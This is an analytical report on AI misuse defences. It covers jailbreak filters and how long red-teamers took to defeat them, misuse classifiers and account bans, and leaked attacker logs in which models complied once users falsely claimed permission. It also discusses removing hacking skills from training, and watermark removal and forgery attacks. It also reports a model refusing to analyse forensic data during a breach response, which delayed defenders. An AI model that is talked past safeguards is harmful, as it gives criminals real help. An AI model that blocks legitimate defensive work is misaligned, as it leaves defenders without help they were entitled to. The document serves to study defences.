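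Amazon's jailbreak was very probably the trigger, but it was not enough alone. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said that the White House asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix or withdraw the model and that Amodei declined. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access. Officials also regarded Mythos as more dangerous than any rival model, so they might have ignored the same flaw in another company's model. The administration and Anthropic were already in a legal fight over military use of Anthropic's models, but no public evidence shows that this influenced the decision.

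The order is therefore poor evidence of how badly the filter had failed. Officials were reacting to a reported flaw in an unusually capable model and to the company's refusal to withdraw it. Anthropic restored public access on 1 July. Its new classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also raised more false alarms during ordinary programming.

### The published times to defeat

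The table below separates expert hours into finder's hours, the time the successful person or team spent, and pooled hours, the total for everyone who tried, including those who failed. The two aren't directly comparable, because a filter could survive 1,700 pooled hours and still fall to one talented person who spent 30 hours on it. Calendar days are available only when a filter faced attackers over a known period.

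Even the hours spent finding a jailbreak do not form a single trend. The rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours comes from one team's tests on biology. Anthropic's figures come from paid red-teamers who had to get the model to answer eight set questions, and the short times for GPT-5.6 come from experts with inside information about cyberattack filters. Still, the figures show that skilled people have usually needed hours or days of work to find a new universal jailbreak in a well-defended model.

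| Date | Safeguard and attackers | Full or universal bypass, in expert hours | Partial bypass, in expert hours | Calendar days | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported January 2025 | Anthropic's prototype, paid red-teamers | None in more than 3,000 pooled hours | Not reported | None in about 60 days | Willison |
| February 2025 | Anthropic's public test | One universal; about 3,700 pooled hours in the whole test | Not reported | Held for 5 days | Anthropic |
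| Reported December 2025 | First model, UK testers, biology | 10 minutes, using a public weakness | – | – | UK AI Security Institute |
| Reported December 2025 | Model released six months later, same testers, biology | More than 7 hours | – | – | UK AI Security Institute |
| Reported January 2026 | Old pair of classifiers | 27 hours, average of four finders | – | – | Anthropic |
| Reported January 2026 | Exchange classifier | 100 hours | – | – | Anthropic |
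| Reported January 2026 | Two classifiers in sequence | Found outside the paid programme; hours unpublished | 33 hours on average | – | Anthropic |
| Reported January 2026 | Probe and classifier | None on all eight questions in 1,736 pooled hours | 30 hours, at least six of eight questions | – | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | Fable 5, UK testers | None reported by 30 June | A few hours for single answers; two more days for some longer tasks | – | SiliconANGLE |
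| June 2026 | Fable 5, Pliny the Liberator | None shown | Claimed, but Anthropic disputes it | Claimed soon after launch | SecurityWeek |
| June 2026 | Fable 5, Amazon researchers | None shown | Confirmed; hours unpublished | 2 days from launch to Amazon's calls | Axios |
| Reported July 2026 | GPT-5.6, UK testers with inside information, cyberattacks | Often within hours | – | – | OpenAI |

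## Misuse classifiers, account bans and the move to weaker models

Someone who spends 30 hours looking for a way past a jailbreak filter may lose their account before finding one, if a misuse classifier flags their repeated blocked requests. Misuse classifiers can also catch people whose requests never trigger the filter. But a banned user may return under another account or switch to a model with weaker safeguards.

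### From a score to a ban

Enforcement typically starts with automated classifiers that score conversations for signs of misuse. When a score passes a threshold, the case goes to another program for review or to an investigator, who may read the conversations and check for links to known criminals. The developer then decides how to respond. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists warnings, suspensions and terminations, and banned users can appeal. Google also disables malicious accounts on Gemini, its main AI model.

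Review is necessary because malicious conversations are rare. Suppose 1 conversation in 100,000 is malicious, and a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Out of 10 million conversations, 100 are malicious. The classifier flags 95 of them, along with about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. The general formula is:

share of flags that are correct = s·m / (s·m + f·(1 − m))

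Here m is the share of conversations that are malicious, s is the share of malicious conversations that the classifier catches, and f is the share of harmless conversations that it wrongly flags. Even if the classifier caught every malicious conversation, still just under 1% of its flags would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct, f would have to fall about a hundredfold, to roughly 1 in 100,000. If each flag came from a different account, a company that banned people after one flag would ban about 105 innocent users for every offender.

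A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose another program confirms 95% of the correct flags and dismisses 99% of the false ones. About 90 malicious conversations and 100 harmless ones remain, a list that human reviewers can use.

### Combining signals across an account

Several flags on one account can be much stronger evidence than one. Suppose 1 account in 100,000 belongs to an offender, and the classifier flags 95% of offenders' conversations and 0.1% of everyone else's. An account with two conversations, both flagged, then has about a 90% chance of belonging to an offender. This assumes that the classifier's mistakes are independent, which they often aren't. A teacher of computer security might set it off every day for the same innocent reason. In the extreme case, where 1 harmless user in 1,000 sets off the classifier every time and the others never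 do, a second flag adds no evidence and the chance stays below 1%.

Heavy use also produces false flags. Even if the classifier's mistakes are independent, a harmless user with 1,000 conversations has about a 26% chance of getting two or more false flags. The developer therefore has to compare each user's number of flags with how much they use the model.

A different kind of evidence is usually more informative than another flag of the same kind. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts behind a covert influence operation that posted under invented American and Chinese-immigrant identities. The accounts asked ChatGPT to write code to automate logins on several social media platforms and to polish work reports, which revealed how the operators tried to avoid detection. Few people who want help with a work report also manage a set of invented identities.

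Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, describe how Anthropic combines signals into a risk score from 0 to 100. They applied it to 832 accounts that the company had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The score adds the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Multiplying these parts would give zero whenever one was zero, so a user who had built working malware but had not yet attacked anyone would appear to pose no risk. Adding them avoids this, but the total measures how concerning a case is, not how likely an attack is to succeed.

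The number of attack techniques an account used only weakly predicted its score. The account with the maximum score of 100 belonged to an espionage group that had used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts had each used about as many. The group's account stood out because the group had built a system in which Claude carried out much of the attack by itself. Accounts that used Claude to move through a network after breaking into it averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. That result is partly circular, because the scoring method gives such activity a high weight.

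The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and his co-authors acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. They analysed only accounts with enough detail, so the percentages may not hold for all the accounts Anthropic banned.

### What attackers' own logs show

Companies' reports cover only the misuse that they catch. Talos, the security research arm of the technology company Cisco, instead analysed prompt logs from attackers' own computers for *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published on 4 August 2026. The attackers had accidentally exposed the logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

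Talos found that attackers across platforms usually got models to comply by claiming they had permission to do what they were asking. It found no sophisticated jailbreaks. One man running a bulk-mail operation was warned that his plan was close to phishing. He then claimed, without proof, that the recipients were his own former users, and the model stopped objecting.

Another attacker was building a tool to flood websites with traffic and knock them offline. The model eventually began to refuse, but it had already written the basic tool. Someone else gave up on a model with safeguards and switched to an uncensored version, which completed the task without refusing. Some attackers spread a project over several sessions, and only a developer who monitored the whole account could have connected them.

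These easy successes are consistent with the 30 or 100 hours that red-teamers needed to beat Anthropic's filters, because those filters covered questions about weapons of mass destruction, and very few users need the forbidden answers. By contrast, testing a server for weaknesses is legal with the owner's permission and usually a crime without it, and the request itself doesn't prove who owns the server. A developer can check the user's authorisation outside the conversation. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic now directs riskier security work to a verification programme for people who defend computer systems.

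The logs also show that novices who got answers produced malicious tools that worked but did little, and that they struggled to improve them. Skilled attackers got far more out of the same kind of help.

The Talos evidence comes from people who carelessly left their logs exposed, and largely from computers running cloud-based coding tools. It probably misses more careful attackers and people who use only an open-weight model on a private machine. Axios reports that the hackers mostly used closed models, but the way Talos found the logs would have favoured that result.

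### Bans, appeals and returning users

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day. At that rate, software must have made most of the decisions. The total includes accounts banned for breaking any of the company's terms, including its rules on which countries may use Claude, so it is a poor measure of how many users were dangerous.

Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in the same six months, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of the number appealed. In the previous half-year, it received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, or about 3%. The higher rate could mean that the company was banning more innocent people or reviewing appeals more generously.

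Successful appeals amounted to only 0.4% of bans in early 2026, but many people banned by mistake never appeal. If 11% of all bans had been mistaken, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million people. That estimate is probably too high, because users who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal.

OpenAI counts networks instead of accounts, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports more than 40 disrupted since February 2024. One network can involve many accounts, so the two companies' totals are not comparable. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers moving from early experiments to "industrial-scale" use of generative models, which suggests that bans have not driven them away from AI.

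Neither Anthropic's total nor OpenAI's shows how many banned users came back. Someone who opens ten accounts and loses all ten adds ten to Anthropic's count. What matters more is how much of the time an offender has a working account. If an account lasts d days on average before a ban and a replacement takes r days to get, that share is:

time with access = d / (d + r)

An offender whose accounts last three weeks and who can replace each one in a day has access about 95% of the time. If the developer closes each account after a day and a replacement takes a week, that falls to about 13%. Faster detection and harder sign-up both reduce access, but a large number of bans may only mean that accounts are easy to replace.

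Offenders can also use someone else's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. They stole companies' API keys, the codes that let a program use a model at the owner's expense. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Banning the attackers' own accounts would not have stopped this, because the requests came through a real customer's account.

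Anthropic disrupted every operation in the report, but often after serious harm had been done. Another affiliate had taken data from about 200 organisations, all customers of a single software provider, before Anthropic stopped it.

### Moving to a weaker safeguard

A banned user can also try another company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work, citing a Chinese influence operator as an example. Each company then has only part of the evidence, and perhaps none has the account history that would expose the whole operation. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with industry partners and the authorities where appropriate, which should help.

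Protection varies so much between providers and kinds of request that switching companies can be easy. The UK AI Security Institute found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some systems, and that some malicious requests needed no jailbreak. Testers broke open-weight models very quickly, and the less well-defended hosted models about as quickly. Someone turned away by the best-defended company may therefore not need an open-weight model, or the expensive hardware to run a large one.

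Anthropic's September report is consistent with this kind of displacement between one company's models. The misuse cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. None involved the more heavily guarded Fable or Mythos models, apart from one case of distillation, which means training another model on a model's answers to copy its abilities. This is only weak evidence that the stronger safeguards worked, because Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two of the nine months covered, and the report would not include any misuse of Fable that went undetected.

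Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot ban them or patch their copy, and removing the trained refusals takes little compute. The main remaining limit on misuse is what the model can do.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AISI, estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On long simulated attacks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI considers the results on long attacks weaker evidence because it had fewer such tests. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

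Later that month, the Chinese company Moonshot planned to release the weights of a stronger model, Kimi K3. The UK institute and CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, tested it. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive work. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a well-protected company would be a harder target.

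The testers had switched off the US models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, but users of the public versions would face those safeguards. K3 might be more useful to someone who cannot get past them, even though it is less capable.

### Removing hacking material from training

Removing an open-weight model's refusals cannot unlock a dangerous skill that the model never learned. Moonshot tried to keep such skills out of K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company had noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the training text and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. It removed both from the version it meant to release, but kept general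 coding tasks.

Moonshot then compared this version with one trained without the removal. Each model had three attempts to exploit a recently disclosed flaw in real software, such as the Linux kernel, using the source code and a short hint about the flaw. Constantin (2026) reports the company's results in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
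|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks, but took away only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The rest must have come from general training, or from security material that Moonshot missed. A model that learns to find and fix ordinary bugs also learns much of what it needs to exploit them, so a developer probably can't remove most of the hacking ability without harming the coding ability that customers want. Removal may work better where the dangerous knowledge is more separate from useful skills, as the UK institute's early evidence suggests it sometimes is.

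Someone with the weights could also train the model on hacking material again. That would take more data, skill and computing power than removing a refusal, but a well-funded group could presumably do it.

Moonshot said it aimed only to keep its open release from exceeding the capabilities of models already available, and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. By its own figures, the release met that aim, and DeepSeek's open model had already scored higher. Because attackers could use DeepSeek's model instead, the removal did little to limit what they could get.

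### Whether displacement makes strong safeguards pointless

Critics can argue that strong safeguards mainly obstruct honest people, since criminals will switch to other models. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* calls this burden on defenders a "safety penalty". When Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, suffered a breach in July 2026, the company's main cloud model refused to analyse forensic data, which delayed the response. Talos argues that attackers with unconstrained models face no such delay.

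Judging by the logs that Talos itself studied, attackers switch models less readily than this argument implies. One did switch to an uncensored model, but the attacker with the flooding tool spent a long time trying to get past a model's refusals. The ShinyHunters affiliates kept using a stolen key to a hosted model when they could have downloaded an open one for free. They may have wanted the better model, or just the convenience. Either way, a safeguard that made them switch would have forced them to give up that advantage, much as Iraqi bombers gave up distance and safety when jamming pushed them from radio to wires.

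The main answer to the critics is the UK institute's adaptation buffer, the time that strong safeguards give defenders to use a new ability before attackers do. For cyber, the institute estimates that defenders have 4 to 7 months to find and repair flaws before attackers get the same help. Many organisations would struggle to work that quickly. The estimate also does not establish how soon open models will match the unusually large advances that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

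The closed model's safeguards delay attackers only if they hold against most people during those months. Where a simple claim of permission was enough to get past them, as in the Talos logs, attackers had the closed model's abilities straight away, and the lag in open models gave defenders no extra time. The argument is much stronger for a model like Fable 5, whose cyber safeguards took experts hours or days to beat even partially. It is also stronger for cyberattacks that need the most capable models than for scams or bulk mail, which weaker models can already handle.

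Safeguards are therefore still useful, though displacement limits what they can achieve. The Hugging Face case is a good argument against refusing defenders, but not against guarding the strongest models. Defenders benefit from the delay only if they can use those models during it, so a company that adds strict filters also needs a quick way to verify people who are responding to an attack.

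## Watermarks on AI-generated text and images

A watermark is a hidden signal in AI-generated content that lets other people later detect that an AI made it, unless an adversary has removed the signal or used a generator that never adds one. Watermarks are used after the model has answered, whereas filters, bans and the removal of hacking material from training are meant to keep a model from giving dangerous help.

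### How a detector reads a marked text

A language model usually has several good candidates for the next word. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". An ordinary model chooses among them with a random number. A watermarking program uses a secret key and the last few words to decide which candidates to favour. The favoured set changes at every step, so readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can recompute the sets and count the favoured words.

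In a simple design, about half the words in an unmarked text would be favoured ones by chance. The detector measures how far a text exceeds that:

z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

T is the number of words and g is the number of favoured words. T/2 is the count expected by chance, and √(T/4) is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance fluctuations. If 130 of 200 words are favoured, the excess is 30 and the standard deviation is 7.1, so z is 30/7.1, or 4.2.

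If someone edits the text until only half of the marked words remain, about half of the replacements will be favoured words by chance, so the excess shrinks to 15 and z falls to 2.1. With a text four times as long, edited just as heavily, z returns to 4.2 because the excess quadruples while the standard deviation only doubles.

Human writing occasionally scores high too, so the detector's owner has to choose a threshold. About 5% of unmarked texts score above 1.645, and about 0.1% score above 3.1. A university that checked 10,000 essays written without AI would wrongly flag about 500 at the lower threshold and 10 at the higher one. The edited text above, with its z of 2.1, would be flagged at the lower threshold but not at the higher one. An adversary therefore only has to weaken the watermark until the text scores below the threshold, which takes less editing if the owner has set a high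 threshold to avoid false accusations.

Some texts are hard to watermark because the program has few words to choose from. Only one word can correctly follow "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia". Computer code has the same problem, and so does proofreading, where nearly all the words are the human author's. In such texts z rises more slowly with length than the formula's example suggests.

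Simple text watermarks make favoured words more likely, which can harm the writing. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text was published in *Nature* in 2024. According to Nature Asia, it offered one mode that gave up a little quality for a stronger mark and another that preserved quality. Anthropic, which uses a version of SynthID-Text, compares the method to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi in place of dice. The moves are still as unpredictable to the players as dice rolls, but someone who knows pi can recognise the sequence afterwards. The detector scores how well each word fits the key, and editing the text lowers the score.

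DeepMind found SynthID-Text easier to detect than earlier watermarks on several publicly available models. It also compared users' ratings of about 20 million Gemini responses and found no significant difference between watermarked and unwatermarked answers. The large sample makes the quality result convincing, but the users were not trying to remove the watermark, so the comparison does not test how well it resists removal.

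### Image watermarks and signed records

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes a watermark for images that uses two neural networks. An encoder makes faint changes to a finished image, and a decoder checks for them. Google trains both on altered images so that the signal survives ordinary handling. The version it offers to partners can also carry 136 bits of information, enough to distinguish between customers or models. By October 2025, Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames.

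The researchers tested the partner version on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of everyday alteration, such as cropping, compression, filters and overlaid text. With the false-positive rate set at 0.1%, the decoder detected 99.98% of the marks. With every alteration at its most severe setting, it detected 99.72%, while the best rival detected 83%. Detection was lowest, at 98%, for combinations of alterations at full strength.

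The test was fixed and Google chose the alterations, so it is good evidence that marks survive normal internet use but much weaker evidence that they survive adversaries. Gowal and his co-authors aimed to make large-scale attacks by outsiders too expensive, and they do not claim perfect security.

A signed provenance record is stored in a file's metadata, not in the picture itself as a watermark is. It states, for example, that an AI system made the picture, and its cryptographic signature shows whether anyone has changed the record or the picture since. The common standard is C2PA, named after the industry coalition that maintains it. The record gives a definite answer where a watermark gives a probability, and it can hold more information. But websites and programs often discard metadata by accident.

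| What happens to the content | Watermark | Signed record |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the whole file | Stays | Stays |
| Someone converts or compresses the image | Usually stays | Often disappears |
| Someone takes a screenshot | Usually stays | Disappears |
| Someone pastes text into another document | Stays | Plain text cannot carry one |
| Someone tries to fake it | Possible for some designs without the key | Requires a trusted signing key |

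The two therefore complement each other for images. Plain text has only the watermark.

### The impossibility result

A strong watermark is one that an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove without seriously harming the content's quality. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that no watermark can be strong if two assumptions hold. The result applies even if the detection key is secret and the attacker doesn't know which scheme the developer uses.

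The first assumption is that the attacker can judge whether an altered answer responds to the original request as well as the unaltered one did. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality reasonably often, and that enough of these changes can turn one good answer into almost any other.

To keep false positives on human writing rare, a detector must classify only a small fraction of the good answers to a request as watermarked. An attacker who moves at random from one good answer to another will therefore probably end up at one without a watermark. The new answer doesn't have to preserve the original meaning. For example, a student who wants to cheat can use any essay that would earn the same grade.

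The researchers demonstrated their attack on three text watermarks, using news articles completed by Llama 2, a small model. GPT-4 then compared each altered text with the original on a scale from −1 (strong preference for the original) to +1 (strong preference for the altered text), with 0 meaning no strong preference.

| Watermark | Average z before | Average z after | GPT-4's average preference |
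|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 6.2 | 1.6 | −0.09 |
| Unigram | 8.2 | 1.5 | −0.08 |
| EXP | 3.5 | 0.7 | −0.07 |

The loss of quality was small, although the preference scores cover only texts on which the attack had succeeded. All three averages fell below the 5% threshold of 1.645. KGW's average was so close to that threshold that many individual texts presumably still scored above it, but few would have set off a detector with a threshold of 3.1.

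Both assumptions are plausible for essays, and Zhang and colleagues expect them to become easier to satisfy as models improve, since a model that can write a good answer can usually recognise one. They are less secure for narrow requests, which have fewer good answers for an attacker to move between. This helps the defender little, because a narrow request also leaves less room for a watermark, and no room if it has only one good answer.

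The theorem concerns what a determined attacker can do, but it doesn't specify how much effort the attack takes. According to the paper, weaker watermarks can still make cheating and misinformation harder, help trace an exact copy of a text, and keep AI-generated material out of training data.

### Later tests of removal and forgery

Tests in 2026 mostly agree with the theorem for text. *Vaporizer* (2026) tested several recent text watermarks against attacks meant to preserve the text's meaning. Provable Robust Watermarking was the most resistant, and automatic paraphrasing was the most effective attack overall. However, attacks that removed a mark more completely tended to damage the text more. Anthropic says it expects light editing to leave some of its own watermark's signal but a complete rewrite to destroy it.

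Removal rates may overstate an adversary's success against image watermarks. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that someone who removes a watermark wants the image to pass as ordinary, but that the removal can itself leave traces. Detectors built to spot particular attacks caught at least 99% of the altered images at a target false-positive rate of 1%. In a separate check of 750 images from five attacks, only one image had lost its watermark, kept its quality and escaped detection.

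That is an impressive result for the defender, but the detectors were tested on attacks they had been built to detect. A new attack might leave different traces or none, and the paper shows that traces are not inevitable. A 1% false-positive rate is also high for screening pictures on the open internet. If one picture in 1,000 had lost its watermark this way, fewer than one in ten of the detector's alarms would be correct. The method is better suited to an investigator who already has reasons to doubt a particular photograph.

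In the opposite attack, forgery, an adversary puts a company's watermark on content that its model never produced, perhaps to discredit a genuine photograph as fake or to blame the company for something vile. *RLSpoofer* (2026) describes a forgery method that achieved strong results against six text watermarks after training on only 100 pairs of texts, without access to the key or the detector.

Making a watermark harder to remove can make forgery easier because, as *DualGuard* (2025) explains, the mark also survives malicious edits. Someone could change the dose in a marked answer about a medicine and leave nearly every other word alone, and the detector would still attribute the text to the original model.

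Image watermarks also show a conflict between resisting removal and resisting forgery. *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation* (2026) compared watermarks for models that build a picture piece by piece. Even attackers with no inside access could remove several of them, but those marks were hard to forge. BitMark was exceptionally hard to remove, but attackers could forge it when the detector's threshold was loose enough to catch pictures from models trained on marked images. Developers might want such a threshold to keep synthetic pictures out of their training data. According to the paper, people could then add a fake mark to their own photographs to stop developers from training on them.

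Google tries to limit forgery by making each mark depend on the picture, so a mark copied from one image should not work on another. A company can also store a compact fingerprint of everything its model generates, and require both a watermark and a matching fingerprint before identifying something as the model's output. Storing and searching billions of fingerprints is expensive, and chance matches become more common as the collection grows.

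### Public detectors and unmarked generators

A watermark detector is most useful when anyone can use it, but that includes adversaries. They can check after each change to a text or picture whether the mark is still there, and stop as soon as it is gone. The automatic grader in Anthropic's public jailbreak test gave contestants the same advantage. Adversaries without a detector have to guess how much to change. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka says that because outsiders don't know which words carry Claude's mark, they would have to change many of them, which could make the text worse.

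Developers can respond by limiting how often each person may use the detector, or by restricting it to people they trust. But then an ordinary newspaper reader can't use it to check a suspicious photograph. Restricting access also gives incomplete protection, because some attacks don't need a detector. RLSpoofer didn't use one, and *Exploring Weaknesses of Generative Image Watermarks against Latent Frequency Masking* (2026) describes an attack on image watermarks that succeeds without one. On the other hand, the one publicly detectable scheme in the *Vaporizer* tests failed against every attack.

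The simplest way to avoid a watermark is to use a generator that never adds one. Like the Iraqi bombers' return to wires, this requires no new invention. Open-weight models are the obvious choice, because whoever runs one also controls the program that picks its words and can leave out the watermarking step. A detector for Claude's key also finds nothing in text from another company's model, even if that text carries a different watermark.

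Companies also had a commercial reason to leave out watermarks. Search Engine Journal reported that OpenAI scrapped its plans to watermark ChatGPT's text after almost 30% of surveyed users said they would use ChatGPT less if it did. A company that watermarked its text when others didn't risked losing customers to them.

### The European Union's marking duties

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the Commission's final guidelines exclude some content from the marking requirement, including translations, source code and short outputs.

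The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) is a voluntary way to comply. Companies that sign it generally have to mark content with both a signed record and a watermark, but plain text needs only the watermark, and only above 200 tokens. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the drafters discussed this threshold with the main providers, and that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said watermarking harms quality only in very short texts. The threshold also makes statistical sense because short texts give a detector too little to count.

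The code deals with the problem of public detectors by compromise. Companies must normally offer detection free of charge, and to the general public if the public may see the content. They may restrict detectors for watermarks in plain text to verified experts, such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, until the technology becomes more reliable. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a similar arrangement, in which anyone can check a file for Claude's signed record but the text detector is in private preview for eligible organisations.

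The code requires companies to assess how well their marks resist removal, copying and tampering, but it sets no minimum success rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, each company may use its own. The Act requires robustness only "as far as this is technically feasible", so a company could probably comply with a mark that a skilled adversary can remove.

The European Commission counted 103 signatories to the section for providers on 18 November 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Its list did not include xAI or the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. The legal duty still applies to any of these four that offer a generative system in the EU. But no regulator can make someone mark what they generate on a private computer. The code is also less strict with open-source developers, who need only advise users against removing metadata marks,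 while other companies must forbid it.

The law also has effects outside Europe. Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the marks to Europe, and it has extended them to many models released before August. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in Google's work on SynthID and other transparency tools. Most people who use a leading company's model will soon produce marked content without having to do anything.

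### Labels for people who aren't hiding

The best argument for watermarking by default is that most people who generate a picture or a paragraph have no reason to disguise it, and few will bother to remove an invisible mark. Platforms can then label the content automatically, archivists can record where it came from, and developers can leave it out of training data. A legal duty shared by developers also removes most of the commercial disadvantage that worried OpenAI.

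The case for watermarks is much weaker when people have something to hide. Suppose half the pictures in a collection are AI-generated and a detector finds marks in 60% of those. A picture without a mark then has about a 29% chance of being AI-generated, down from 50%. If the people who made the generated pictures wanted to deceive, and only 10% of those pictures still carry a mark, the chance falls only to 47%, so an investigator learns almost nothing from the missing mark. If the public learned to trust unmarked pictures, it would be easier to fool than if it had never heard of watermarks.

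Cooperation may also be less common than the argument assumes. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, whom Uuk cites, points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know it is AI-generated. If platforms display the watermarks prominently, advertisers and publishers who mean no harm will also have a motive to remove them.

Honest users face a different problem when readers treat the mark as proof of authorship. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who use Claude to clean up, translate or format their own press releases could produce documents that carry an AI signature. Light proofreading would often leave a text mark too faint to detect. But a translation carries the full mark, because Claude chooses every word. A supported file that Claude has processed also gets a signed record. Anthropic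 acknowledges that its text mark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited.

Watermarks are useful as labels where occasional mistakes do little harm and most people don't tamper with the mark. A detected mark is reasonable grounds for asking someone how they used AI, but poor grounds for punishing them, because it may have been forged or come from innocent editing. For a photograph that could sway an election, a signed record from the camera that took it would be better evidence that it is real than the absence of an AI company's watermark.

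## What attack and defence cost each side

Someone can avoid a watermark by switching to a generator that never adds one, and spend almost nothing. Insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan also adapted cheaply, while their opponents spent billions. According to Trebbi and colleagues, a bomb cost between five and several hundred dollars. The United States spent roughly $4 billion a year on research and development against IEDs, and from 2007 it allocated another $50 billion to vehicles built to withstand them. JIEDDO spent $2.3 billion on one jamming programme, and insurgents switched to another trigger that cost about the same.

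*How the IED Won* (Shell, 2017), written by a US Navy bomb-disposal officer, reports that a $265 device could disable a $525,000 armoured vehicle, a ratio of about 1 to 2,000. It adds that bombs became cheaper over the course of the wars, while armour, jammers and mine detectors became more expensive. Defenders also spent money on experiments, and *U.S. Military Learns to Fight Deadliest Weapons* (Higginbotham, 2010) describes a JIEDDO armour researcher preparing to blow up a test target in a bunker in Chesapeake Bay. One JIEDDO officer said that $600 of parts could tie up between $1.2 billion and $2 billion.

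That remark compares one bomb with equipment that protected troops from thousands. Comparing totals is fairer. The Afghan records include about 80,000 bombs that exploded or were neutralised first by troops. At $265 per bomb, the parts cost about $21 million. Trebbi and his co-authors put spending on defences at $80 billion or more, so the defenders still spent nearly 4,000 times as much. The true ratio was lower, because insurgents also had to train bombmakers and replace those they lost, and because the $80 billion seems to include equipment that went to Iraq.

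Defenders also pay for ideas that fail. In April 2005 Paul Wolfowitz, then the Pentagon's second-in-command, called for $30 million for a counter-bomb device called the JIN. Commanders were so unimpressed by its test results that they refused to take it, and it never reached Iraq, according to *The JIN debacle still a few kinks to work out* (Harper's, 2007). An insurgent whose new trigger failed lost a few dollars' worth of parts.

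### Why old defences stay on the bill

Suppose bombers know three ways to set off a bomb, and the defence against each costs $1 billion a year. The army has to pay $3 billion every year, even if bombers use only one of the three, because they could return to the others. The army can't tell from attack records which defence it could safely drop, since bombers may have abandoned a method only because the defence against it works. The bombers pay nothing to keep an old method available, as long as someone remembers it.

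AI developers have a similar problem with old jailbreaks. Timm, Struppek and colleagues explain in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that developers patch the exact wording of widely shared jailbreaks, but the idea behind one can still work in new words. Progress in one area may also leave others exposed. An expert's attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 but none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four areas tested, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more.

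A developer can cover many old attacks with one classifier, whereas an army needs separate machines to counter bombs triggered by radio signals, wires and pressure plates. But the developer still has to keep the old attacks in its training and test sets, or a later update may let them through again.

### Whether the spending on bomb defences was good value

Trebbi and colleagues roughly estimated the value the coalition got from its spending in Afghanistan. For coalition soldiers, they used a value of a statistical life of $10 million. Economists derive this measure from what people will pay to reduce a small risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average.

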